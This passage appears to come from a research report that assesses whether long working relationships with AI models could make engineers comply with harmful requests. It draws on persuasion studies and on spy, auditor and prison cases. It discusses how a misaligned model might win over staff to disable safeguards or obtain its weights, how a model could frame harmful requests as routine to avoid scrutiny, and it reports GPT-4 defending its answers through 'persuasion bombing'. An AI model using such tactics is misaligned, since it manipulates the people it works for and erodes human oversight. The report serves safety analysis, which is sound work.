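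About 60% of people whose conversation had been about hobbies also followed advice, so much of the compliance did not depend on discussing a serious problem or on instructing the model to give advice. Personal information about the participant raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice about as often when the stakes were higher, and the rate stayed above 60% even for the highest-stakes advice.

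These are self-reports, and people may say they followed advice when they didn't. More importantly, these people wanted help with their own problems. A person who sees a doctor at a model's suggestion is pursuing their own goal, whereas a person who installs an app because a partner asked is doing something for the partner. The engineer often follows advice that serves his own goals at work, and a manipulative model would benefit if he mistook a request that served the model for more of the same.

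The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which measured real payments, also found compliance after a single conversation, but the effect was gone months later. Compliance with a harmless or worthy request can therefore come quickly and leave no lasting disposition to comply. For a safety case, a long trial has to show more compliance than a single conversation produces. If a model can get three-quarters of people to act on its advice after 20 minutes, a high rate of compliance after six months would not by itself show that the six months made a difference.

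### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry that a long relationship with a model would make an engineer dangerous to his employer combines three claims: people grow more attached to a model over weeks, attachment makes them comply more, and they comply even when asked to do harmful things at work.

There is moderate evidence that attachment grows. Closeness rose over five days in a trial of about a thousand people, and separation distress rose over four weeks in a trial of about two thousand. But the growth was small, and some related feelings declined. None of the trials randomly assigned people to a long or short period with the model, so the growth could partly reflect people getting used to the survey questions or expecting the study to end. No trial lasted longer than four weeks, so the data don't show whether the trend would continue, flatten or reverse over six months.

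The claim that attachment makes people comply has much less support. The best evidence again comes from Kirk's trial, where warm models raised attachment and also raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100. Half of the reliance score measured whether people had used the model's information or acted on its advice that week, and the other half measured whether they wished they could consult it between sessions. People were randomly assigned to warm models, so the warmth caused the increase, but it may have done so without involving attachment, for example by making the advice more pleasant to read. The topic of conversation mattered more than warmth. In the first week, reliance was 7 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week it was 10 points higher.

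In *Tailored to you*, people's reports of taking the model's advice rose along with closeness, as they would if closeness led to compliance. But their ratings of the model's competence rose too, and believing that an adviser is competent is an ordinary reason to take its advice. The study ended with a more direct test of reliance. Participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that included some impossible uses in its suggestions. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People whose model remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than others did. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but the researchers did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made, so it could easily be chance.

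A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides evidence against the claim that people comply more as attachment and trust grow. Feeling understood was the only reaction to the conversations that increased over time, and people's intention to act on the advice did not grow with it. The agreeable model produced stronger intentions than the neutral one throughout, so flattery may make people more compliant from the start without the effect building up.

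Kirk's trial may already have produced better evidence. Every week, participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. These tasks could show whether a warm model persuades people to donate more than a cold one does, and whether the difference is larger in the fourth week than in the first. Kirk and colleagues have reserved the results for a separate paper. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) said that influence accumulates with time and that an AI might use the rapport it has built to persuade someone more effectively. Gausen also described human influence as a weak link in risks such as the theft of model weights. But the results given in the talk from the month-long trial were about attachment and wellbeing, so the claim about rapport remains a plausible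 hypothesis.

No trial has tested whether compliance extends to harmful acts at work, and the most direct test would be unethical. In these studies, people were asked to install a safe app, give to charity or follow advice about their own lives, and Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it. The results therefore don't show whether an attached engineer would knowingly disable a safeguard.

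They are more informative about harm that the engineer doesn't recognise. Gressel and colleagues knew that the app was harmless, but the participants who installed it for a stranger on WhatsApp had only the stranger's word that it was safe. An engineer who installs a software package because an agent recommends it is in a similar position, except that he has tools for checking the package and his company may restrict what it can reach. If he doesn't use those tools, he may agree to a harmful request as readily as a harmless one.

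## Are developers easier or harder to influence than paid strangers?

Whether an engineer checks a software package before installing it depends partly on what he knows, whom he answers to and how busy he is, and a paid survey participant differs from him in all three. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the same persuasive model on both groups. The best available evidence comes from experiments with programmers, doctors and consultants, and from experiments that gave members of the public something developers already have, such as a warning about AI or a reason to care about the answer.

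This evidence suggests that developers are probably harder than strangers to argue into something openly risky, but may be no harder to mislead through routine technical advice.

| Trait of developers | Expected effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Harder to influence | Experts resist bad advice better than novices, but still follow much of it |
| Awareness that the model may be misaligned | Harder | Warnings work against open argument, less clearly against subtle suggestions |
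| Accountability to colleagues | Harder, if colleagues care about accuracy | Very little with current AI |
| Motive to think carefully | Harder | Experiments disagree |
| Heavy workload | Easier | Mostly interviews |
| Ambition | Either | Almost none |
| Belief in the project | Either | Inconsistent correlations and a single case |

### What expertise protects against

An expert can recognise bad advice that a novice would accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measured how much expertise helps. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,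 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience therefore cut the damage substantially, from 60 percentage points to 37, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong after only ten good suggestions. Unlike radiologists reading a mammogram, though, engineers can often test a suggestion by running the code.

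Running the code protects developers less than they might expect, because insecure code usually still works. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The effect may be smaller in other tasks. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment on writing C code in which people with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs. Both experiments used early assistants, which made their mistakes by accident.

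*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) is more relevant to a misaligned model. It studied coding assistants whose training data an attacker had poisoned so that they would suggest insecure code. Developers who used such an assistant were more likely to use vulnerable code, whatever their level of security expertise. They wanted to finish a task and used the code the assistant supplied, so it didn't have to change their minds about security.

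The most obvious difference between an AI company's staff and survey participants is that the staff know how AI models work, but it is unclear whether this makes them harder to influence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy highly relied on the AI more, even though they trusted its competence less. The paper also cites earlier research that used objective tests of AI knowledge, in which people who knew less were more receptive to AI. Self-ratings probably measure confidence as well as knowledge, and engineers who train models may have a lot of both.

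People trained in the faults of AI can still be misled by it, as a trial with doctors shows. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of the others, after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

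There is some direct evidence that learning about AI helps people resist being persuaded by it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training, which made them harder for an AI to persuade afterwards. The exercise also raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted. A company would therefore learn little about how resistant its staff are by asking them how well they understand AI.

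How easily developers are influenced may depend more on their familiarity with the particular question than on their general knowledge of AI. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* tested how biased information from an AI affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and found that people who had come across the subject before were less affected. Staff at AI companies have probably discussed access to a model's weights many times, so they may be harder to influence on that than on the hundreds of small technical choices that nobody discusses.

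Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that even a person who spots every bad suggestion may not notice that the suggestions have changed which problems seem worth thinking about. In one experiment Requarth describes, estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced them as much as they did students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. Requarth chose this and other examples as favourites, so they show that experts can be blind to influence, but not how often. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet followed scientists over time as they use AI in their own field, and that scientists' training might protect them better than the estate agents' training did.

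### Warnings that work and warnings that don't

AI company staff know that a model might be misaligned, and many have read about models that deceive people in tests. They are like participants who read a warning in an experiment, except that the staff read theirs long ago and it wasn't about a particular conversation.

Warnings can work well against open argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each talked to a model trying to change their view on a political topic. Some first read a short notice explaining that models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce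 people's general trust in AI.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. This had no detectable extra effect, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. If general suspicion is enough, developers should benefit from theirs, even though they would rarely know a misaligned model's goal.

Warnings may be even more effective if they arrive during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface disclosed a model's manipulative tactics to participants as they chatted. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the model's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points among people who saw no disclosures. An engineer would benefit only if his company had a system that could recognise the tactics, and that system might detect little if the model persuaded people with plausible technical claims.

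The main evidence against relying on warnings comes from a study in which the AI didn't argue with people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Participants wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI tool, instructed by the researchers to favour one side, offered to complete their sentences. In the first of two experiments, with 1,485 people, the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They even moved the opinions of the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of them.

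The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Some read a warning about the tool's bias before writing, and others learned about it right after. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who weren't told. About three-quarters of the tool's users thought its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

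It is unclear why the warning failed here but worked in the political conversations, since the wording, models and topics all differed. A plausible explanation is that a warning helps people resist what they recognise as an argument, and a phrase that completes their own sentence doesn't feel like one. If so, developers' awareness of misalignment will protect them most when a model argues for something, and least when it drafts a plan or configuration file that they then edit.

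Other experiments suggest that knowing about an influence doesn't remove it. Requarth describes a 1997 study by Fogg and Nass in which a computer praised people who played a guessing game with it. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, those who knew the praise had nothing to do with how they had played still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers debriefed shoppers after a model had tried to sell them a book. The share who kept their chosen book fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, although some may have kept it just because they liked it.

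All of these warnings were also recent, and the AI really was biased or insincere each time. An engineer has heard for years that models might be misaligned and has worked through thousands of sessions in which nothing seemed wrong. People tend to stop reacting to alarms that are usually false, so the engineer's suspicion may have faded too. These experiments were too short to show how long a warning's effect lasts.

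### The consultants who argued back

When an engineer doubts a model's answer, the easiest response is to question the model about it. A study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that this can go badly. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how researchers followed 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetorical tactics in the model's replies.

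When consultants asked the model to justify its recommendation, it usually defended the recommendation instead of reconsidering it. It first added statistics and detail to support the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. Under further pressure, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

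The study measured what the model wrote when people challenged it. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds or accepted a wrong answer, or mention a comparison group that checked the answers another way. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the model persuades people or wears them down until they accept its output, but the counts of tactics can't establish that. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor predictor of how often it succeeds. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and its successors may respond to criticism differently.

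The number of participants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, so they may be a subset of the 244.

The study is still important for understanding developers because its participants were professionals doing their usual kind of work, and doing what companies ask of a careful human reviewer. GPT-4 had no known motive to mislead them. A misaligned model with such a motive could defend a false answer at least as hard.

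Questioning a model can also expose its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated how likely a model's guess was to be correct before and after talking with the model. Their estimates rose less when the guess was wrong. Participants who saw the model's arguments were also more accurate about its wrong guesses than participants who didn't. In 40 cases, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by probing it in several ways, or both. Questioning seems to work when the model is honestly mistaken and its mistakes are inconsistent with each other. A model that knew the truth and was hiding it might stay consistent for longer.

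Developers may also be more willing than the public to argue with a model. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them talked to an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. They apparently thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Engineers know that models often change their answers when someone objects, so they may argue more, though nobody has tested this.

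It is safer to check the model's answer against another source, as Walsh recommends. Engineers can do this more easily than consultants because they can read the documentation, run a test or look at the logs. But some of their decisions can't be checked this way. For example, whether an agent needs broader access to finish on time is a matter of judgement, and the agent may have more information about the task than anyone they could ask.

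### Colleagues, workload and ambition

An engineer who grants an unusual permission may have to justify it to a manager or a security team, which should make him more careful than a survey participant, who never has to explain her answer to anyone. A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports this. Students used an automated aid in a simulated flight task, and those who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to make errors from relying on the aid.

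The benefit of accountability probably depends on what the engineer has to account for. If his manager notices every delay but rarely checks permissions, accountability gives him a reason to approve requests faster. He may also expect less blame for a mistake that the agent suggested and a colleague approved.

Workload probably makes developers easier to influence. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff monitor a company's networks for signs of attack. These teams have traditionally struggled with false alarms, but as they delegate more to AI models, they worry more about missing real attacks because everyone relied on the model. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites similar interviews with software developers, who often trusted AI suggestions too much and could become less vigilant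 when the code looked plausible, especially about security. The habit of approving an agent's requests almost automatically is consistent with these findings.

We can learn from interviews what problems experienced people worry about, but not how often those problems occur. Survey participants aren't especially patient either, since many earn a fixed fee and so have good reason to finish quickly. Overwork would make developers easier to influence than these participants only if it reduced their attention more than boredom reduces the participants'.

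There is almost no evidence on whether ambition makes developers easier or harder to influence. An ambitious employee might find a bribe from a model more tempting, but would also have more to lose if caught.

Belief in the project could also make developers either easier or harder to influence. Someone who thinks AI will do enormous good might be reluctant to slow a model down, while someone who joined the company because AI could be catastrophic might watch it closely. People's general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how easily it sways them. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, people who already trusted AI were less swayed by its biased content, but people who assumed that machines are objective were more swayed. In Talk2AI, the four-week Italian study, people who trusted AI reported more change in their opinions. Believing that AI is important may also make a model's claims about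 itself seem worth taking seriously.

### Two people who knew what the program was

Two well-known cases involve people who knew much more about a program than a survey participant would. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and used rules to turn the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary had watched him work on the program for many months and must have known what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

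The secretary had spent months near the program while someone else built it, and she asked for privacy almost as soon as she used it. The case therefore suggests that knowing how a program works may not prevent a personal reaction to it. It isn't evidence that such a reaction needs time to develop, though it is often told as a story about a long relationship with a machine.

She may have made the request because she felt that ELIZA understood her, or only because she was typing something personal that she didn't want her employer to read.

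Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, spent much longer with a model. In autumn 2021, he began testing LaMDA, Google's conversational model, for discriminatory language and hate speech. Over the following months, he came to believe it was sentient. He took his case to Google's management, who rejected it, and he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. In June 2022, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He published conversations with LaMDA and spoke to the *Washington Post*, and Google dismissed him in July.

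Lemoine's case resembles the scenario in which a model convinces an employee that its restrictions are unfair to it. He had technical knowledge, an official duty to look for faults in the model, and a job he could lose. He acted on his belief, with serious consequences for himself, and appears to have been sincere. But he did not disable a safeguard or copy the model's weights. He acted publicly, and he told his managers what he thought before he told a newspaper.

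Lemoine's case shows that an engineer who understands language models can come to believe that one is a person, but not how common that reaction is. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. That suggests fewer than 1% believed this strongly enough to announce it, but it gives little evidence about how many colleagues had milder feelings and kept quiet.

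It is also unclear how much Lemoine's conclusion depended on months of contact with LaMDA rather than on his own disposition. He told the *Post* that he reached it as a priest, not as a scientist, so his religious beliefs seem to have mattered more than anything he knew about software. He might have come to the same view after an afternoon. Some of his questions, about LaMDA's feelings and sentience, also invited the answers he received.

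ELIZA had no goals, and there is no evidence that LaMDA was trying to win Lemoine over. A model that did try might have a stronger effect, and it could look for the people most likely to respond. But if the effect depended mainly on Lemoine himself, a deliberate attempt might fail with nearly everyone else.

### Do people think harder when more depends on the answer?

Most persuasion experiments give participants little reason to care whether they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, participants were not paid for accuracy, and the researchers say they can't know whether people would judge the advice better if more depended on it. An engineer has a lot at stake in some decisions. Two sets of experiments have varied what people stood to gain or lose, and their results differ.

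In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

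In the third study, which reminded people of the money before every question, the stakes made people a little more cautious about the AI and a little more accurate. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. But they were still far from matching people who had the same money at stake and no access to the AI, who declined 41% of the time and got 27% right. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite work by Shaw and Nave, in which neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated people's tendency to follow a mistaken AI.

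Higher stakes made people rely more on bad advice in the experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025). Participants looked at pictures of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided which had a disease, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. Others read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but needed to be more accurate to keep it.

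The second group took longer to decide but followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often. With low stakes, people who thought for longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but with high stakes they were not. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. The result needs replication because only 52 people took part, and none of them were experts in the diagnosis task.

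The two results may differ because only one group had an alternative to relying on the AI. People answering the film questions could say they didn't know, while Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis. An engineer usually has an alternative too, since he can postpone a decision or ask someone else. When a deadline or an outage prevents that, high stakes may make him more likely to rely on the model.

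In both sets of experiments, people knew how much was at stake before they decided. An engineer also knows the stakes if a model asks him to disable a safeguard, but not if a harmful choice looks like a routine technical decision, such as which software package to install or how long to keep logs.

As an invented example, suppose a developer catches 90% of harmful requests that look risky and 10% of those that look routine. If the consequences of a mistake became much worse, he might catch 95% of the risky-looking ones, but he would still catch only 10% of the routine-looking ones because he wouldn't know that anything was at stake. A model that could choose how to present its request would make it look routine and would still succeed 90% of the time. Some requests are hard to disguise. Access to the weights looks important however an agent phrases the request, but a change to the logs may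 not look important until months later, when someone needs a record that no longer exists.

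## What do long working relationships between people show?

The longest experiment on AI persuasion, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, ran for eight weeks and gave its participants nothing valuable to guard. Human institutions have decades of records on people who had something valuable to guard and dealt regularly with someone who wanted it. There is a reasonable amount of evidence on three kinds of relationship: those between spies and the officers who recruit them, auditors and their clients, and prison staff and prisoners. The questions for each are what share of long relationships went wrong and whether their length was the cause.

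### How intelligence services recruit

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes recruitment as a cycle of six steps. An officer spots someone who might have useful information, assesses that person's access and motives, develops a relationship, and only then asks the person to spy. Training and regular meetings follow, and finally the officer hands the spy over to a colleague or ends contact.

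The traditional account of why people agree is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego (or excitement). Burkett thinks this account leads officers to hunt for weaknesses and to treat their spies as flawed people who need controlling. He prefers RASCLS, a set of six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- reciprocation, the urge to repay a favour
- authority
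- scarcity, which makes a fleeting opportunity look more valuable
- commitment and consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done
- liking
- social proof, the habit of copying what others do

The bribes and blackmail that Dassanayake and colleagues imagine fit MICE, while the slow campaign of helpful suggestions they also imagine is much closer to RASCLS. Burkett has a low opinion of blackmail because people who spy under threat tend to be angry and do just enough to avoid punishment. That might not reassure an AI company much, though, because a model would need an accomplice only once to get a copy of its weights.

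Commitment is the principle that most resembles the slow campaign. An officer might first ask someone for something harmless that isn't public, such as an office's internal telephone directory. Once the person has handed that over, they find it easier to hand over something more secret, because refusing would be inconsistent with having helped before. Burkett's historical example is American airmen captured in the Korean War. Their captors got them to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write the admission down, expand it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to war crimes, and many of these came to believe, for a time, that they had committed them. But they were prisoners, so their case is a poor guide to how people would act if they were free to leave.

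Not all of these techniques take months. Cialdini once bought two chocolate bars he didn't want from a boy scout who had first tried to sell him a more expensive circus ticket. The scout's apparent concession made Cialdini feel that he owed one in return, and the exchange took less than a minute.

Even in espionage, the worst damage can come early. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's KGB counterintelligence chief, told him that the KGB's only real concern was his safety, and that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of virtually all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, near the start of what became nine years of spying.

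Burkett argues from cases and from Cialdini's experiments, and gives no success rates. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) comes closest to a count, covering 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Its figures for three periods add up to 120 people who volunteered, 57 recruited by foreign intelligence services, and 30 recruited by friends or relatives. Cultivation by a professional therefore accounts for little more than a quarter of these 207 known cases.

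The 30 people whom friends or relatives recruited may be more relevant to an engineer. Their trust presumably grew for ordinary reasons, and someone made use of it later. An engineer's trust in a model that writes good code would be similar.

We can't tell from either group what share of long relationships ended in betrayal, because nobody has published how many people refused. Herbig reports how long people spied (56 of the 209 did so for at least five years), but not how long recruiters spent on them beforehand. The record therefore shows that patient recruitment sometimes works, but not how often, or whether a hastier approach would have worked as well.

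### Auditors who know their clients

There is much better data on auditing. An auditor checks a company's accounts, usually for years, and the company pays for it. Regulators worry that familiarity makes auditors trusting, or reluctant to confront people they know. But an auditor who knows the business may also catch problems a newcomer would miss. An engineer who has supervised a model for months could change in either way too.

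American law partly addresses the worry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews the work, to change at least every five years (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The company may keep the same audit firm. In 2003 the General Accounting Office studied whether firms should have to rotate too, and doubted that this was the most efficient remedy.

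The strongest evidence for the worry comes from two accounting researchers, Singer and Zhang, who measured how long errors in company accounts went undiscovered. In their sample of 3,465 companies, errors lasted about 2% longer for each extra year a company had kept the same audit firm, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). After ten years the difference was 18%, so an error that would have lasted 20 months under a new auditor lasted nearly 24. Tenure beyond ten years made no significant difference. In *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), Singer and Zhang conclude that long tenure impairs audits.

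Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a mathematical model of how companies and audit firms choose each other over time, and found that longer tenure makes audits cheaper and better and misstatements rarer. Compulsory rotation of firms would remove these benefits.

Both findings could be true, because Cheynel and Zhou study how often the accounts are wrong, while Singer and Zhang study how long an error survives. An auditor who knows the client well may prevent more errors but be slower to notice the ones that got through, having already checked that part of the books and been satisfied. If engineers are similar, then after months of supervising a model they would miss fewer faults, but the ones they missed would last longer. A careless model would mostly have more of its faults caught, while a patient one would benefit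 from the longer life of any fault that got through.

It is hard to tell whether tenure causes any of this, since companies that keep their auditors differ from companies that change them. A company with something to hide might replace a strict auditor and keep a lenient one for years, so long tenure would go with bad audits without causing them. Compulsory rotation makes the effect of tenure easier to identify because the law, not the company, sets when the relationship ends.

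Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited examined 171 cases between 2003 and 2019 in which the five-year rule forced a change of lead partner. According to CFO Dive, they found no decline in audit quality as the partner's tenure grew and no material improvement after the change. If anything, serious misstatements were more likely in the first year or so under the new partner. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) notes that the researchers urge caution about that last result because the sample was small and misstatements are rare.

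This is the best evidence in any of the three cases about the effect of length itself, and it gives little support to the idea that familiarity corrupts. But it covers at most five years, and the audit firm stayed the same, so the new partner inherited the old partner's files and probably some of their assumptions. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* finds that audit firms make costly efforts to avoid disruption and failed audits when partners change. An AI company that moved engineers between projects without similar efforts might see more go wrong.

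Averages may also hide the relationships that matter most. *Audit Quality in Initial Audit Engagements*, which studied American companies outside finance, found that for clients whose audits were poor, a new firm's first audit was significantly better than its later ones. A new auditor seems to help where something was already wrong, and a safety case is mainly about such relationships.

Finally, most clients are not trying to deceive anyone, so the auditing results are better evidence about whether familiarity makes people miss ordinary mistakes than about how well they resist someone who is trying to win them over.

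### Small favours in prisons

Prison is the closest of the three cases to an AI company in one respect, because the party under supervision is often the one trying to win over the supervisor. Officers can't enforce every rule all the time, and they need prisoners' cooperation to keep a wing running, so it often makes sense for them to bend a small rule.

*Games Criminals Play*, a 1981 book by Allen and Bosta, describes how prisoners exploit this. According to a summary in Corrections1, a trade publication, prisoners select an officer who seems empathetic, overworked or fair, and build rapport through light conversation, compliments and shared complaints about policy. The next stage begins when the officer bends a small rule, which gives officer and prisoner a shared secret. The bent rule serves the same purpose as the telephone directory in Burkett's account.

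The escape of two murderers from the Clinton prison in New York in June 2015 is an unusually well-documented example. Gene Palmer, an officer there, had been trading favours with one of them, Richard Matt. In a statement reported in Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*, Palmer said that Matt gave him paintings and information about other prisoners' offences. In return, Palmer supplied paint, brushes and hamburger meat, moved prisoners around, and altered electrical boxes.

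Joyce Mitchell, who worked in the prison's tailor shop, was directly part of the escape plan, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break*. She was also accused of hiding hacksaw blades and other tools in meat that she put in the shop's freezer, according to Good Morning America. Palmer's favours are closer to the risk an engineer faces. Paint and brushes are harmless, but the same exchange of favours came to include altering electrical boxes for a convicted murderer.

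Favours alone would not have got the prisoners out. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) reports the state Inspector General's finding that staff failed to carry out required routine searches of employees' bags, which let Mitchell bring in tools. The other prisoner, David Sweat, spent 85 nights out of his cell working on the escape route without anyone noticing. AP reports that the Inspector General blamed chronic complacency and described the lapses as longstanding. Such complacency also grows with time, but it had spread to staff who had no particular relationship with either man. It is impossible to say how much the long acquaintance between Palmer and Matt contributed.

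Other evidence suggests that long acquaintance isn't necessary. Between 1995 and 1998, the Texas prison system disciplined 508 security staff under a rule against personal relationships with prisoners. These relationships typically developed over weeks and months, and most of the violations came within the employee's first three years. This makes it unlikely that the danger simply builds up with years of service. It doesn't prove that new staff are easier to corrupt, because many people leave prison work quickly and a large part of the workforce is always new.

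A relationship developed even faster in a recent English case. LBC's *Prison officer who had inappropriate relationship with drug dealer* describes a 19-year-old who had been an officer for about four months and was in charge of 64 prisoners. The officer and one of those prisoners had 5,441 contacts on Snapchat, or more than 50 a day, in the 14 weeks before the prisoner moved to another site. An engineer's contact with a model can also be intense from the first week.

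Experience may even protect people against manipulation. In *The truth about sex behind bars*, Gallant (2026), who spent 16 years in custody, recalls that older officers recognised manipulation early and knew when a conversation had gone on too long. When a colleague was seen getting too close to a prisoner, managers removed her from the site within hours. Gallant blames much of the recent misconduct on cuts that drove experienced officers out; the number of frontline officers fell by about 30% between 2011 and 2017. This is one man's recollection, and the cuts also left fewer people to keep watch, but his account fits the finding that auditors get better as they learn the client.

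Gallant also reports the closest figure to a failure rate, which is that prisons in England and Wales dismissed a record 165 staff for misconduct in the year to June 2024. They employ tens of thousands of people, nearly all of whom deal with prisoners daily, so the dismissal rate is well under 1% a year. The 165 include some staff whom no prisoner talked into misconduct, and leave out some who were talked into it but never caught.

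### Why the known cases mislead

Most of what people know about months-long manipulation comes from cases where it worked. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) interviewed 32 prisoners about how they had formed forbidden relationships with staff. The Clinton prison inquiry drew on more than 175 interviews, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, but it took place because two men escaped. Blake Lemoine's case is well known because he went to a newspaper. Such cases can show how a relationship went wrong, but not how many similar ones didn't.

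An inquiry that looks only at corrupted prison officers can overstate how often small favours lead to corruption. Suppose that prisoners corrupt ten of the 1,000 officers in a prison system, and that nine of the ten began by bending a small rule. Suppose also that 400 of the other 990 officers bent small rules. Then only 9 of the 409 rule-benders, or about 2%, were corrupted, and the rest went no further. Bending rules would still be dangerous in this example, since only 1 of the 591 strict officers (0.2%) was corrupted.

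The known cases are also only the ones that were discovered, which biases them the other way. Herbig expects that there are more spies who haven't been caught or publicly identified. A careful manipulator who takes two years is probably less likely to end up in court than one who exchanges 50 messages a day with a teenager. If so, the records overrepresent hasty attempts, and length matters more than it appears to.

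Research on whole institutions avoids some of this. *Staff as a conduit for contraband* notes that earlier work used non-random samples, each from a single jurisdiction. It instead compares contraband levels across 301 prisons in six states, including prisons where little went wrong. But it measures conditions in whole prisons and doesn't record what happened between individual officers and prisoners.

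### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A case officer can cultivate only a few people at a time, while a model can talk to every member of staff on the same day. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a think-tank paper about using AI in espionage, discusses both AI's place in the recruitment cycle and its scalability. If each of 1,000 employees had one chance in 1,000 of giving in during a year, the chance that at least one would do so is

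1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

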